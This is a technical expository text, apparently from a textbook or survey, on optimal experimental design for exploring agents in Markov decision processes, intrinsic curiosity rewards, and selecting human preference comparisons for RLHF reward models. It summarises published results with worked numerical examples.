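In a bandit problem, the learner can take any action in any round. A robot or a survey drone has less freedom, because each action also affects where it will be next. To measure something at the far end of a building, a robot must first drive there, and it takes other measurements on the way.

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ is the next state. The agent controls which states it visits only through its policy, which here gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning finds policies that collect a lot of reward. An agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment has no such reward, so it needs another way to rank policies.

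### The design is the share of time spent in each place

Suppose an agent follows a policy for a long time, and let d(s, a) be the share of steps in which it is in state s and takes action a. This visitation distribution is a continuous design. Each step gives one measurement with features f(s, a), so the information matrix is

M(d) = Σ d(s, a) f(s, a)f(s, a)ᵀ.

Not every set of shares is possible, because in the long run the agent enters a state as often as it leaves it. For every state s′,

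Σₐ d(s′, a) = Σ d(s, a)P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. These conditions are linear in d, and so is M(d). Maximising log det M(d) is therefore still a concave problem, with some extra linear constraints. To turn a solution into a policy, the agent takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total share of state s.

The problem is harder to solve in terms of the action probabilities. An agent that tosses a coin before each of two steps, going left for heads and right for tails, returns to its start half the time, while an agent that tosses once and goes the same way twice never does. Averaging two policies' action probabilities therefore generally produces different visits from averaging the visits directly. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proves that the entropy of the visited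 states, a common measure of coverage, is concave in d but not in the policy.

Entropy is closely related to the D criterion. If every state has its own unknown value, M is diagonal and log det M is Σ log d(s). Hazan and colleagues list this sum, up to a constant factor, as an alternative to entropy and note that it may encourage uniform coverage more strongly.

For example, suppose a carriage moves an instrument along a track with positions −1, 0 and 1, and the measured quantity follows a parabola. The carriage has to move one position at every step, so from either end it can only return to the middle. Every policy therefore spends half its steps at 0, and none can achieve the D-optimal design, which spends a third at each position. The best policy moves left and right equally often from the middle, which gives weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and a D-efficiency of 94.5% relative to the unrestricted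 optimum.

### Each optimisation step trains a policy

The equivalence theorem now compares a design only with other reachable designs. Let v(s, a) = f(s, a)ᵀM⁻¹f(s, a) be the prediction variance. As before, the slope of log det M from the current design towards another is the average of v under the other design, minus p. A reachable design is therefore optimal exactly when no policy has an average prediction variance above p.

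For the carriage, v is 4 at the ends and 2 in the middle. Under every policy, the carriage spends half its time in the middle, so v averages exactly 3, the number of parameters. This proves that the design is the best one available, even though it fails the ordinary test because v exceeds 3 at the ends.

The Frank–Wolfe method from the section on computing designs now works as follows:

1. Compute v for every state and action under the current mixture of policies.
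2. Treat v as a reward and find the policy that collects the most of it.
3. Stop if that policy's average reward is close enough to p.
4. Otherwise, give the new policy a share α of the effort.

Suppose the carriage starts with 40% of its visits at −1, 50% at 0 and 10% at 1. The variances are 2.5, 2 and 10, and the policy that collects the most variance alternates between 0 and 1, averaging 6 per visit. Shifting 37.5% of the effort to this policy produces the best reachable design in one step. By the same argument as for ordinary designs, the ratio 3/6 guarantees that the starting design is at least 50% as efficient as the best reachable one. Its actual efficiency is 86%.

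Hazan and colleagues prove that, for any smooth concave score, training on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) policies is enough to reach an error of ε, regardless of the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, and their bound for it grows with the number of states.

Mutný, Janik and Krause (2022), in *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, point out that the change of variables makes the problem much smaller. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are up to about 10⁵² trajectories but only 8,000 visitation shares. They assume that the experimenter knows the transition probabilities, and ask how to carry out the optimal design in a limited number of episodes. Repeating the same random policy is inefficient because the actual visits often differ from the design by chance. If the design sends half the episodes left and half right, ten independent coin tosses give a five–five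 split only 25% of the time. Their adaptive method counts the places already visited before choosing each new policy. On average it can't beat the optimal visitation distribution, but it approaches that optimum faster than repeating one policy does. In their simulated grids, the gap to the optimum shrank roughly as 1/T² after T episodes, compared with 1/√T for the repeated policy.

They also applied it to a drone survey of a genus of African trees, and to a drug study in which each patient is an episode and a doctor can draw blood only five times, at least three time steps apart.

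If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can't compute the best policy for step 2. *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes a related difficulty that arises even when the agent knows them. A Frank–Wolfe step in a bandit selects one action, which the learner can take immediately, but in a Markov decision process it returns a visitation distribution, which the agent can approach only over an episode.

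Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design*, handle unknown dynamics by running a low-regret learning algorithm on a reward chosen so that pursuing it gathers the data the design calls for. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, so a policy's value is linear in the average features it encounters, and a policy can be treated like an action in a linear bandit. Their method drops poor policies in phases and concentrates on measurements that help evaluate the rest. They construct an example in which any algorithm designed only for low regret needs more episodes than theirs by a factor of the number of features.

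### Rewards that an agent gives itself

Neural networks have far too many weights for anyone to compute M⁻¹, so researchers use intrinsic rewards as substitutes for prediction variance. Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on curious control systems dates from 1991, and several methods from 2016 to 2020 are still standard baselines:

- **Prediction error.** The agent predicts what will happen next and rewards itself for being wrong. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM, 2017) does this with learned features that ignore changes unrelated to the agent's actions. Random network distillation (RND, 2018) trains one network to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The copying error is large for unfamiliar inputs.
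- **Information gain about the dynamics.** VIME (2016) keeps an approximate posterior over the weights of a network that predicts the next state. Its reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posteriors after and before each transition.
- **Disagreement.** Plan2Explore (2020) trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and rewards the variance of their predictions. It does this inside a learned model of the environment, so the policy can seek out disagreement before visiting the place in reality.

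In the linear model with noise variance σ², the expected squared prediction error is σ²(1 + v), the disagreement between plausible models is σ²v, and the information gain is ½ log(1 + v). All three increase with v, so if the noise is the same everywhere, maximizing any of them selects the same next measurement.

### The noisy television

Prediction error can badly mislead an agent when the noise differs from place to place. The standard example is a television that shows random pictures. No amount of data makes the next picture predictable, so an agent that rewards itself for prediction error can watch forever. Suppose a new corridor has a noise variance of 0.01 and a reducible variance of 0.04, while the television has a noise variance of 1 and the agent already knows its average picture.

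| Situation | Squared prediction error | Disagreement | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, first visit | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| Corridor, after 100 visits | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Television, always | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

RND has the same weakness for a different reason. Its target network has no noise, but every random picture is a new input, so the copying error stays high. ICM ignores a television that changes by itself, but fails if the agent has a remote control, because the random pictures then depend on the agent's actions.

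Disagreement is safer, but it can still favor noisier observations. If the agent also has to learn the average picture and starts with little knowledge, disagreement about it after n visits is roughly σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. A television with 100 times the corridor's noise variance therefore gets 100 times the corridor's bonus after the same number of visits. The information gain is about ½ log(1 + 1/n) for both.

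### Discount what the same trajectory has already probed

Plan2Explore scores each step separately. If a planned path crosses the same uncertain junction ten times, it gets full credit ten times, even though the first crossing would remove most of the uncertainty. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a reward called conditional information gain, which applies the chain rule for information gain to the steps of a trajectory.

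To compute this, they replace the posterior over models with an ensemble of M networks. Each network k predicts the state at each step as a Gaussian with its own mean and a noise variance σ² that all the networks share. The noise has the same entropy whatever the policy does, so maximising the information is again maximum entropy sampling. Replacing the mixture of M Gaussians with a single Gaussian of the same covariance turns the entropy into a log determinant.

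Used directly, this score saturates. Five networks can only supply information about which of the five is right, at most log 5 or 1.6 nats, so one revealing step may leave nothing to reward afterwards. Joseph and colleagues therefore reduce the covariance to a smaller matrix K with one row per step. Let δₖ(t) be network k's prediction at step t minus the ensemble average. Then

K(j, t) = average over k of δₖ(j)ᵀδₖ(t).

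The diagonal entry K(t, t) is the disagreement that Plan2Explore uses. Other entries are large when the networks disagree in the same way at two steps. With q the number of dimensions of the state, the score for a trajectory is

log det(K + σ²qI).

As in greedy selection, the determinant grows by one factor for each new step, so the score splits exactly into rewards

r(t) = log(K(t, t) + σ²q − kᵀA⁻¹k).

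A is the part of K + σ²qI for the earlier steps, and k contains the entries of K that link step t to them. The subtracted term is the disagreement at step t that the earlier steps already account for.

If two steps each have a disagreement of 1 and σ²q is 0.1, the first step's reward is log 1.1 = 0.10. The second step's reward is also 0.10 if the networks disagree about something unrelated, but it is log(1.1 − 1/1.1) = −1.66 if they disagree in exactly the same way. Plan2Explore would give both steps a reward of 1. The logarithmic reward has the form of D-optimality, but it is an approximation. After the reduction to K, it is no longer an upper bound on the information gain, and it ignores some correlations between dimensions.

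### Results on twelve tasks

Joseph and colleagues compared conditional information gain with six other rewards, all in DreamerV2, a learning system that plans in imagined trajectories of about 15 steps. Three of the six were ICM, RND and Plan2Explore. The fourth, APT, rewards reaching states far from those already seen. The fifth, E3B, computes a prediction variance from the current episode alone, and the sixth multiplies E3B's bonus by Plan2Explore's. The methods explored without any task reward. The study measured the number of successes in grid mazes and coverage of the possible positions or configurations in simulated robot tasks. Each method had five runs per task.

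| Task | Ordinary version | With a noisy television |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom (maze) | CIG best, about 10 times Plan2Explore | CIG best, then Plan2Explore |
| KeyCorridor (maze) | CIG and APT about equal | CIG best, then Plan2Explore |
| ObstructedMaze | APT best, about twice CIG | CIG best, then Plan2Explore |
| AntMaze (walking robot) | CIG best, E3B × Plan2Explore close | CIG best |
| Puzzle 3×3 (buttons) | CIG, APT and ICM about equal | E3B × Plan2Explore best |
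| Cube-Triple (three blocks) | CIG best by a wide margin | Not run |
| Scene (several objects) | Plan2Explore and RND faster than CIG | Not run |

In the three mazes with a television, every method except conditional information gain and Plan2Explore dropped to almost no successes. These two use the same ensemble, so the difference between them comes from the reward calculation.

The new reward had the best average score over all twelve tasks. It had at least a 0.79 probability of beating any one rival on a randomly chosen task. Joseph and colleagues describe it as the only method in the top tier on every task, which is hard to reconcile with APT's win on the ordinary ObstructedMaze. They attribute that win to a match between uniform coverage and the structure of the task, and have no clear explanation for the result on the noisy puzzle. Scene has few configurations, so there was little redundancy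 to remove.

They also tested removing parts of the reward, but only on AntMaze. Without the reduction to K, coverage stopped growing early in training. Without the discount for earlier steps, learning was slower but still steady. Removing the noise term made no clear difference. The method may not carry over to long episodes, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps and errors from a small ensemble would build up.

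### Robots that have to find out their own physics

A robot's body and surroundings have many unknown parameters, such as masses and friction, and most trajectories reveal only a few of them. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first look for the parameters that the data can determine. They compute the Fisher information matrix for the trajectory, discard the directions with small eigenvalues, and greedily select parameters that are well represented in the remaining directions and not redundant with each other. For a simulated humanoid robot with 119 parameters, this left 16, which accounted for 53% of the error in predicting its motion.

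Ignoring the other parameters would be a mistake, because their effects can look like those of the selected ones. If F₁₁ is the block of the Fisher matrix for the selected parameters, F₂₂ the block for the others, and F₁₂ and F₂₁ the blocks that link them, the information that remains about the selected parameters is

F₁₁ − F₁₂F₂₂⁻¹F₂₁.

The inverse of this matrix is the covariance of the estimates of the selected parameters when the other parameters are also unknown. Yu and colleagues use the trace of the matrix as the intrinsic reward. In simulation, this reward gave a 22% lower error in predicting motion than one that ignored the other parameters, and a 35% lower error than the trace of the whole Fisher matrix. The average error in the parameters was often about the same, so most of the benefit came from learning the parameters that affect motion.

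They then tested a real robot arm, which had to work out the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, pick the one with the highest friction and balance the stacked cubes.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method, with a learned model of the dynamics | 89% |
| Same reward, with a physics model instead | 42% |
| Selected parameters only, ignoring the others | 17% |
| Trace of the whole Fisher matrix | 8% |

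Most failures came from misjudging a cube's centre of mass, and an error of 2 cm was enough to topple the stack. There were few trials, and the percentages are a little unclear. Three arrangements with six trials each make 18 trials per method, which can produce 89% or 17% but not 42% or 8%.

In a separate test with a wheeled robot, the full method spent 52.5% of its exploration time on mass and friction, while the variants with the two weaker rewards spent 87.5% and 89.5%. This left them less time to diagnose a broken axle or a towed load. This imbalance resembles the problem with maximising the trace of M, which counts a repeated measurement as much as a new one. But the full method also uses a trace, and no variant used a log determinant, so the study doesn't compare the two criteria.

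Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, also found that it matters which unknowns the bonus rewards. They split ensemble disagreement by sense, so that the bonus could favour uncertainty about touch. In simulation, a gripper without touch in its bonus rarely engaged with the object, because it found plenty of uncertainty in empty space. With touch in the bonus, it learned to grasp without any task reward. With four objects, a touch-only bonus kept the gripper mostly on one, and adding vision spread its grasps over about two.

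### Information shrinks faster than error

Most agents also have a task, and add the intrinsic reward to the task reward. The size of this bonus then matters, as well as how it ranks places. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) shows that information gain is the wrong size for the bonus.

Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with unknown probability. After N trials, the next trial is expected to give about 1/(2N) nats of information, but the error in the estimated probability, and so in the action's estimated value, is proportional to 1/√N. At N = 100 the expected gain is 0.005 nats and the error is about 0.05. At N = 10,000 they are 0.00005 and about 0.005. If the agent's exploration bonus is the expected gain times a fixed weight, the bonus eventually becomes smaller than the error, whatever the weight.

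The agent can then permanently abandon the best action. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. After 25 trials of the second action, there is a 3% chance that 10 or fewer have succeeded. With exactly 10 successes, the agent estimates the second action's average reward as 0.4, and another trial would provide about 0.02 nats of information. If the agent adds 1 unit of reward for each nat, the second action scores 0.42, so the agent switches to the first. It never collects the data that would correct its estimate, and it earns 0.1 less per round on average from then on.

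Kandemir and Çelikok prove this for a family of greedy agents whose bonus is a fixed weight times the information gain raised to a power above 1/2. For each such agent, there is a problem with four states, two actions and two steps per episode where the agent has at least a 1/24 chance of taking the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs. With powers below 1/2, the bonus shrinks too slowly and the agent explores too much.

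They were studying active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions for their expected reward plus their expected information gain. In its standard form, regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes for two further reasons. The agent picks actions at random with a fixed preference for good ones, so it never stops taking bad ones. It also values the entropy of the next state, which doesn't fall to zero in a random environment. Kandemir and Çelikok show that this entropy term acts like a noisy television, making regret grow at the same rate even if the agent knows all the transition probabilities and rewards.

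The repair is to take a square root. By Pinsker's inequality, the error is at most proportional to the square root of the information gain, so a bonus that covers it is

2 × (range of future values) × √(ℓ × information gain),

plus a smaller term, where ℓ grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. In the example, with ℓ = 1, this gives the second action a bonus of 0.28 and a total of 0.68, so the agent tries it again. Information-directed sampling allows for the same difference in scale by dividing squared regret by information.

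With this bonus, regret grows as the square root of the number of steps. But when the task stays the same, the proven upper bound on regret is larger than for a confidence bonus computed from the value of the next state, by a factor of the square root of the number of states that can follow an action. Information gain covers every detail of the transition probabilities, although the value depends on only one combination of them.

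Covering every detail is useful if the goals change in response to what the agent has seen, for example because the agent sets its own. A bonus computed for one set of values can fail when the next goal is chosen after looking at the data, and Kandemir and Çelikok give a case where the regret of such a method is almost proportional to the number of episodes. The square-root bonus keeps its guarantee because it doesn't depend on the goal. Older confidence sets for the whole transition distribution give the same protection. If all the goals are fixed in advance, even if the agent doesn't know them, the square-root bonus doesn't have this advantage over a bonus computed for one set of values.

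These are worst-case results for environments with finitely many states. They don't apply to the twelve-task comparison, because an agent with no task reward won't stop exploring just because its bonus is small. They matter once someone adds the same exploration reward, at a fixed weight, to a task's own reward.

### An agent that watches the display instead of the alarm

An agent whose only task is to explore can still choose badly if its reward measures the wrong thing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares policies by the evidence they collect. One policy is at least as good as another if, after enough time, someone could use its records to imitate the other's as closely as required, whatever the environment is like. This comparison doesn't depend on any intrinsic reward, so it can reveal when the policies that maximize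 a reward learn less than they could.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Playing keeps on a display that responds to button presses with random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but switches the display off. In both modes, the agent hears the alarm if it rings.

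Inspecting is better, because an agent that inspects can generate imitation display outputs from the known probabilities. An agent that plays can't recover the answer it skipped, since any period of silence could still end with a late alarm. Several common rewards nevertheless favour playing:

- A count-based bonus, which is larger for rarely seen observations, favours playing whenever the agent adds it up over 64 steps or more.
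- Rewards for surprising observations favour playing whatever the discount on future rewards, because the display never becomes predictable.
- Empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can affect what it observes, favours playing because the buttons work only in that mode.

In another small environment, the policy that maximises the entropy of visited states goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. This entropy, which Hazan and colleagues use as their score, rewards varied states even when they reveal nothing about the unknowns.

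Rewarding information gain about the alarm works better. With any discount or finite time limit, the best policy is to inspect. With no discount and unlimited time, inspecting and playing both earn 2 bits. Under the assumed prior, the chance of a future alarm is only 0.1% after ten silent checks, so on average an agent that plays also ends up almost certain. This tie is a failure only if the agent must be able to answer in every possible world, including one where the alarm rings extremely late. If the agent has unlimited time to listen for the alarm, the three rewards that favour playing also fail only by that standard.

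Rewards for changes in belief can also go wrong by counting the same progress several times. Suppose an agent can see four unknown bits all at once, or see only three of them, one after another. If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities, it is 1.875 for the first option and 1 per bit, or 3 in total, for the second. The agent therefore prefers the option that teaches it less. Information gain avoids this problem because it is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second.

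Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain avoids these failures if there are finitely many possible environments, actions and observations, the prior gives every environment a positive probability, and the agent adds up its gains without a discount. A policy that collects strictly better evidence then always scores higher. The same is true for a reward based on squared changes in probability, and for any other reward whose total is the expected change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the beliefs. Infinitely many environments require further conditions, which the alarm example doesn't meet. An ensemble of five networks doesn't meet the conditions either if none of them matches the real environment.

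They also construct a score that ranks policies correctly for any set of environments by adding up the errors in imitating a list of other experiments, but no general algorithm can compute it. A simplified version led to lower errors than the squared-probability reward in 18 of 22 small planning problems, tied in two and did worse in two. An earlier benchmark of theirs, with 16 target experiments, had produced no wins. In some environments, no policy can learn everything. For example, if the first action reveals one of two bits and the machine then outputs nothing more, every policy misses some information about at least one bit.

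## Choose which human comparisons to collect for a reward model

Some quantities are easiest to measure by asking people to compare, and chatbot developers do this on a large scale. After a language model has learned to predict text, they show annotators a question, called the prompt, with two of the model's answers, and the annotators pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores any answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to its original behaviour. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Answers cost very little to generate, but careful labels are expensive, so developers can generate many more pairs than they can afford to label.

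### The information in one comparison

The standard model of such choices comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), an annotator prefers A with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

The reward is usually linear in features, r(A) = f(A)ᵀθ. The features are numbers that a language model computes internally when it reads the prompt and the answer, and LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of them. The probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the features only through the difference z = f(A) − f(B), so fitting θ is a logistic regression on z (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Comparisons can measure only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no probability.

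As with other yes-or-no outcomes, one comparison adds the block

p(1 − p)zzᵀ

to the information matrix. For the same z, a comparison that the model rates 50:50 has a weight of 0.25 and one that it rates 90:10 has a weight of 0.09, so the even one counts 2.8 times as much.

Evenly matched pairs are often uninformative because the two answers may be nearly identical, which makes their feature difference z close to zero. With a single feature, the information about θ is proportional to u²p(1 − p), where u = θz is the reward gap and p is the probability that the annotator picks the better answer. This is largest at u = 2.4, where p is 92%.

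### From candidate pairs to labels

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can proceed as follows:

1. Generate several answers to each prompt and list the pairs. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so 1,000 prompts give 28,000 candidates.
2. Compute the features of every answer and subtract them to get z for each pair.
3. Estimate θ roughly, from old comparisons or a small and varied first batch, and use it to predict p for each pair.
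4. Compute the best weights with the Frank–Wolfe method, or repeatedly add the pair with the largest p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z.
5. Turn the weights into a list of pairs, add some random pairs for testing, and send them to the annotators.
6. Refit θ and repeat from step 3 with the next batch.

Step 3 is needed because the design depends on the unknown θ, as in other nonlinear models. Two methods avoid it by treating p(1 − p) as constant, so they can choose every pair before labeling starts. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024), Scheid, Boursier and colleagues run Frank–Wolfe once on the candidate pairs. They bound the reward lost on the worst prompt when the fitted model picks the answer, and prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller loss.

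*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to the case where annotators rate or rank a whole list of answers. Its method, Dope, picks lists by the D criterion. In one of the paper's examples, all but one of the questions concern the same two features, and only the remaining question gives information about a third. With 1,000 questions, random choice gives that question one label in a thousand, while the D-optimal design gives it half of the labels.

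Treating p(1 − p) as constant loses little efficiency when the rewards are similar. Scheid and colleagues assume that reward gaps never exceed 2, so p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25, and the simplified design has a D-efficiency of at least 0.105/0.25, or 42%. If gaps could reach 5, p(1 − p) could fall to 0.007, and this lower bound would be less than 3%.

Step 5 has two difficulties. Rounding every count up to a whole number can add one label for each pair in the design, and with 3,072 features an optimal design may need up to 4.7 million pairs. The theory also treats repeated labels as independent, but an annotator who sees the same pair again will probably give the same answer. Repeats should therefore go to different annotators, or the design should cap the weight of each pair.

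### Choose the annotator as well as the pair

Annotators differ in reliability, so Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap by a number β that depends on the annotator and the topic. A higher β means the annotator picks the better answer more consistently. One comparison then adds β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ to M, where p also depends on β. At each step, their method picks the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of M at the current estimate of θ. They prove that the design approaches the D-optimal one as the number of labels grows.

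The most reliable annotator is not always the best choice under this rule. For a reward gap of 1, the factor β²p(1 − p) is 0.20 at β = 1, 0.42 at β = 2 and 0.17 at β = 5. Labels from an annotator who almost never errs show which answer is better but little about how much better. If only the order matters, the D criterion undervalues that annotator. One label provides, on average, 0.65 nats of evidence against the two answers being equally good at β = 5, compared with 0.11 at β = 1, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

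Liu and colleagues compared six methods in a simulation with five parameters and 1,000 labels. They also tested them on PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers, with 14 groups of annotators, 3,072 features and a budget of 5,000 labels. They scored each method on PRISM by using its fitted reward model to choose one of two to four answers per prompt, then averaging the human ratings of the chosen answers.

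| What the method chooses | Variance of θ in simulation (determinant, × 10⁻¹¹) | Average error in θ in simulation | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 5.6 | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Pairs only | 41 | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 2,571 | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs with the widest confidence interval | 282 | 1.99 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
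| Pairs, with p(1 − p) treated as constant | 463 | 1.84 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Neither (random) | 190,035 | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Random choice has a D-efficiency of 12% relative to joint selection, so it would need about eight times as many labels to do as well by that measure. But the true θ in the simulation has length 1.12, so guessing zero would give an error of 1.12, and even the best method's average error was no smaller. The determinant of the estimate's covariance can be small even when θ is poorly known in one direction.

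On PRISM, jointly selecting annotators and pairs gained 1.0 and 0.5 points over random choice, while selecting only the pairs did worse than random at both batch sizes. A guarantee about very large samples may mean little with 5,000 labels for 3,072 parameters. These results support choosing annotators along with pairs, but not D-optimal selection of pairs alone.

Selecting labels in batches takes much less computing time and is only slightly less statistically efficient. In the simulation, joint selection took 1,001 seconds with one label at a time and 18 seconds with batches of 100. Batching raised the determinant of the variance from 5.6 to 9.4, a loss in D-efficiency of about 10%.

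### When the candidates come from a learning agent

A robot has no candidate pairs to choose from until it moves. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies an agent that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. Finding the trajectory pair with the widest confidence interval is intractable in this setting, so the agent uses a form of Thompson sampling. It draws θ at random, trains a policy for it, and records one trajectory from that policy and one from the policy that looked best at the last update.

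The agent asks for no labels until the determinant of its information matrix, computed as if it had labelled every recorded pair, has grown by a fixed factor. It then selects pairs greedily by the D criterion until their determinant is at least as large as it would be from labelling the whole batch once. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded pairs differ only in one feature and 10 only in another, all by the same amount. Labelling each pair once gives a determinant proportional to 90 × 10 = 900. Thirty labels of each kind, with some pairs labelled more than once, give the same value, so 60 labels are enough.

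Their regret bound is of order √(κd³T) for d features and T rounds, up to logarithms, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). The greedy step changes the bound only by a constant factor. They do not guarantee that the method needs fewer labels, because in the worst case any method needs a number of labels proportional to T to keep regret at order √T. In a simulated test of balancing a pole on a cart, the version with design earned the highest reward and needed far fewer labels than the versions without it. The preferences came from the task's own reward function, so the test did not include human error.

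### Width is not enough for ranking

D- and G-optimality depend only on how wide the confidence intervals for the reward gaps are. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that ranking also depends on where each interval lies. An interval from 1 to 5 already shows which answer is better, while one from −0.2 to 0.3 leaves the order unknown, even though it is only an eighth as wide. G-optimality still favours narrowing the wider interval.

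They therefore divide the variance of each gap by the square of the gap and choose the weights w that minimise the largest ratio. The best achievable value is

ρ = min over w of max over z of zᵀM(w)⁻¹z/(zᵀθ)².

The ratio resembles the one for finding the best action in a bandit problem, where XY designs compare actions with each other. Here each candidate pair has a gap, and the aim is to get the sign of every gap right.

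Because θ is unknown, the algorithm starts with a G-optimal batch and then works in phases, like the elimination algorithm for bandits. It drops pairs whose estimated gap is clearly different from zero. At the end it collects fresh labels for all the pairs it chose in the phases, so that the final estimate of θ also has valid confidence intervals.

The number of labels needed is at most ρ times logarithmic factors, plus terms for the starting batch and for accurate intervals. Any method that orders every pair correctly with probability 1 − δ needs at least 8κρ log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average. Here κ is p(1 − p) at the largest reward gap. With gaps up to 2, 8κ is 0.84, so the main term is close to the best possible. With gaps up to 5, 8κ is 0.05, so the lower bound is much weaker.

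The added terms can be very large. For the 100 pairs and 15 features in Zhao and Jun's simulation, with a 5% chance of error, the formula for the starting batch gives more than six million labels. Their experiment used 75 labels and a simplified algorithm, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Zhao and Jun also propose a simple greedy rule, which picks the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

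A pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a half-width of 2 scores 2 − 3 = −1, and one with an estimated gap of 0.05 and a half-width of 0.25 scores 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2. The greedy rule has a proven advantage for one kind of problem, where one of d unrelated pairs has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Choosing by width takes about d/ε² labels, compared with d + 1/ε² for the greedy rule. With 10 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 labels versus 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

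They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, averaging over 50 runs. It led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than any of the five rival methods. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly, while picking the pairs closest to 50:50 started badly and caught up. In a second test, the fitted reward models chose the best of eight answers to each prompt, and two larger reward models scored their choices. The greedy rule again did best on average, but some confidence intervals for its advantage included zero, and its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones.

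In the simulation, the full design method settled the order of more pairs than the other methods, which is what it was designed to do. Picking the pairs closest to 50:50 did much worse than every other method because those pairs all differed along the same direction, so the other directions received few labels.

The general criteria still have advantages. Training a language model against a reward model uses the size of the rewards as well as their order, and it produces answers that were not among the candidates. Liu and colleagues also argue for D because a poorly estimated direction of θ can put answers in the wrong order. A D-optimal design that treats p(1 − p) as constant needs no earlier labels, so a developer can request all the comparisons at once.

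Ranking every pair of answers correctly can also be a poor use of money. Telling which of two answers is better takes about 1/ε² labels when their rewards differ by ε, but choosing the worse one loses only ε in reward. Scheid and colleagues therefore measure lost reward and don't require the correct winner.

### Aim at the trained model

If the goal is a better language model, the design can target that directly. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model's own answer probabilities to fit the comparisons. Quality means expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove upper and lower bounds on the quality lost after n labels. Apart from constants, both are

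tr(GΣ⁻¹)/n,

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the design. In the linear case, G is the covariance of the features among the answers that the best model would give to a prompt, averaged over prompts.

This is L-optimality with weights from the model's behaviour. A feature that hardly varies among the answers the model would give has little effect on quality. Suppose one feature has variance 1 among those answers and another has variance 0.01, and each comparison measures one feature, with the same precision for either. The best split gives 91% of comparisons to the first feature and 9% to the second, in proportion to their standard deviations. The D-optimal split is even and needs 1.7 times as many labels for the same quality.

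G and Σ depend on the unknown θ, so Han and colleagues compute them from the original model and prove that this works nearly as well if training doesn't change the model much. In a simulation with 12 features and 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, their design lost 4% to 44% less quality than Dope, depending on the budget. It lost 58% to 61% less than a single-batch version of ActiveDPO, another selection method.

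They also trained real language models, comparing their design with an arbitrary choice of pairs. With GPT-2-large writing film reviews and only 175 labelled pairs, their design gave a better balance between positive sentiment and closeness to the original model. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and half or more of 160,800 pairs from the Anthropic data, the automatic judge, GPT-4.1, more often preferred answers from the model trained with their design. These tests did not include other designs, so the evidence of an advantage over those comes only from the simulation.

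### Labels from biased judges

Using another language model to compare answers costs far less than paying people, but its judgments may differ from theirs. Checking this judge on typical pairs isn't enough, because a design selects unusual pairs, and errors that cancel on average may not cancel among them. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bias term to the judge's reward gap and estimates that bias together with θ.

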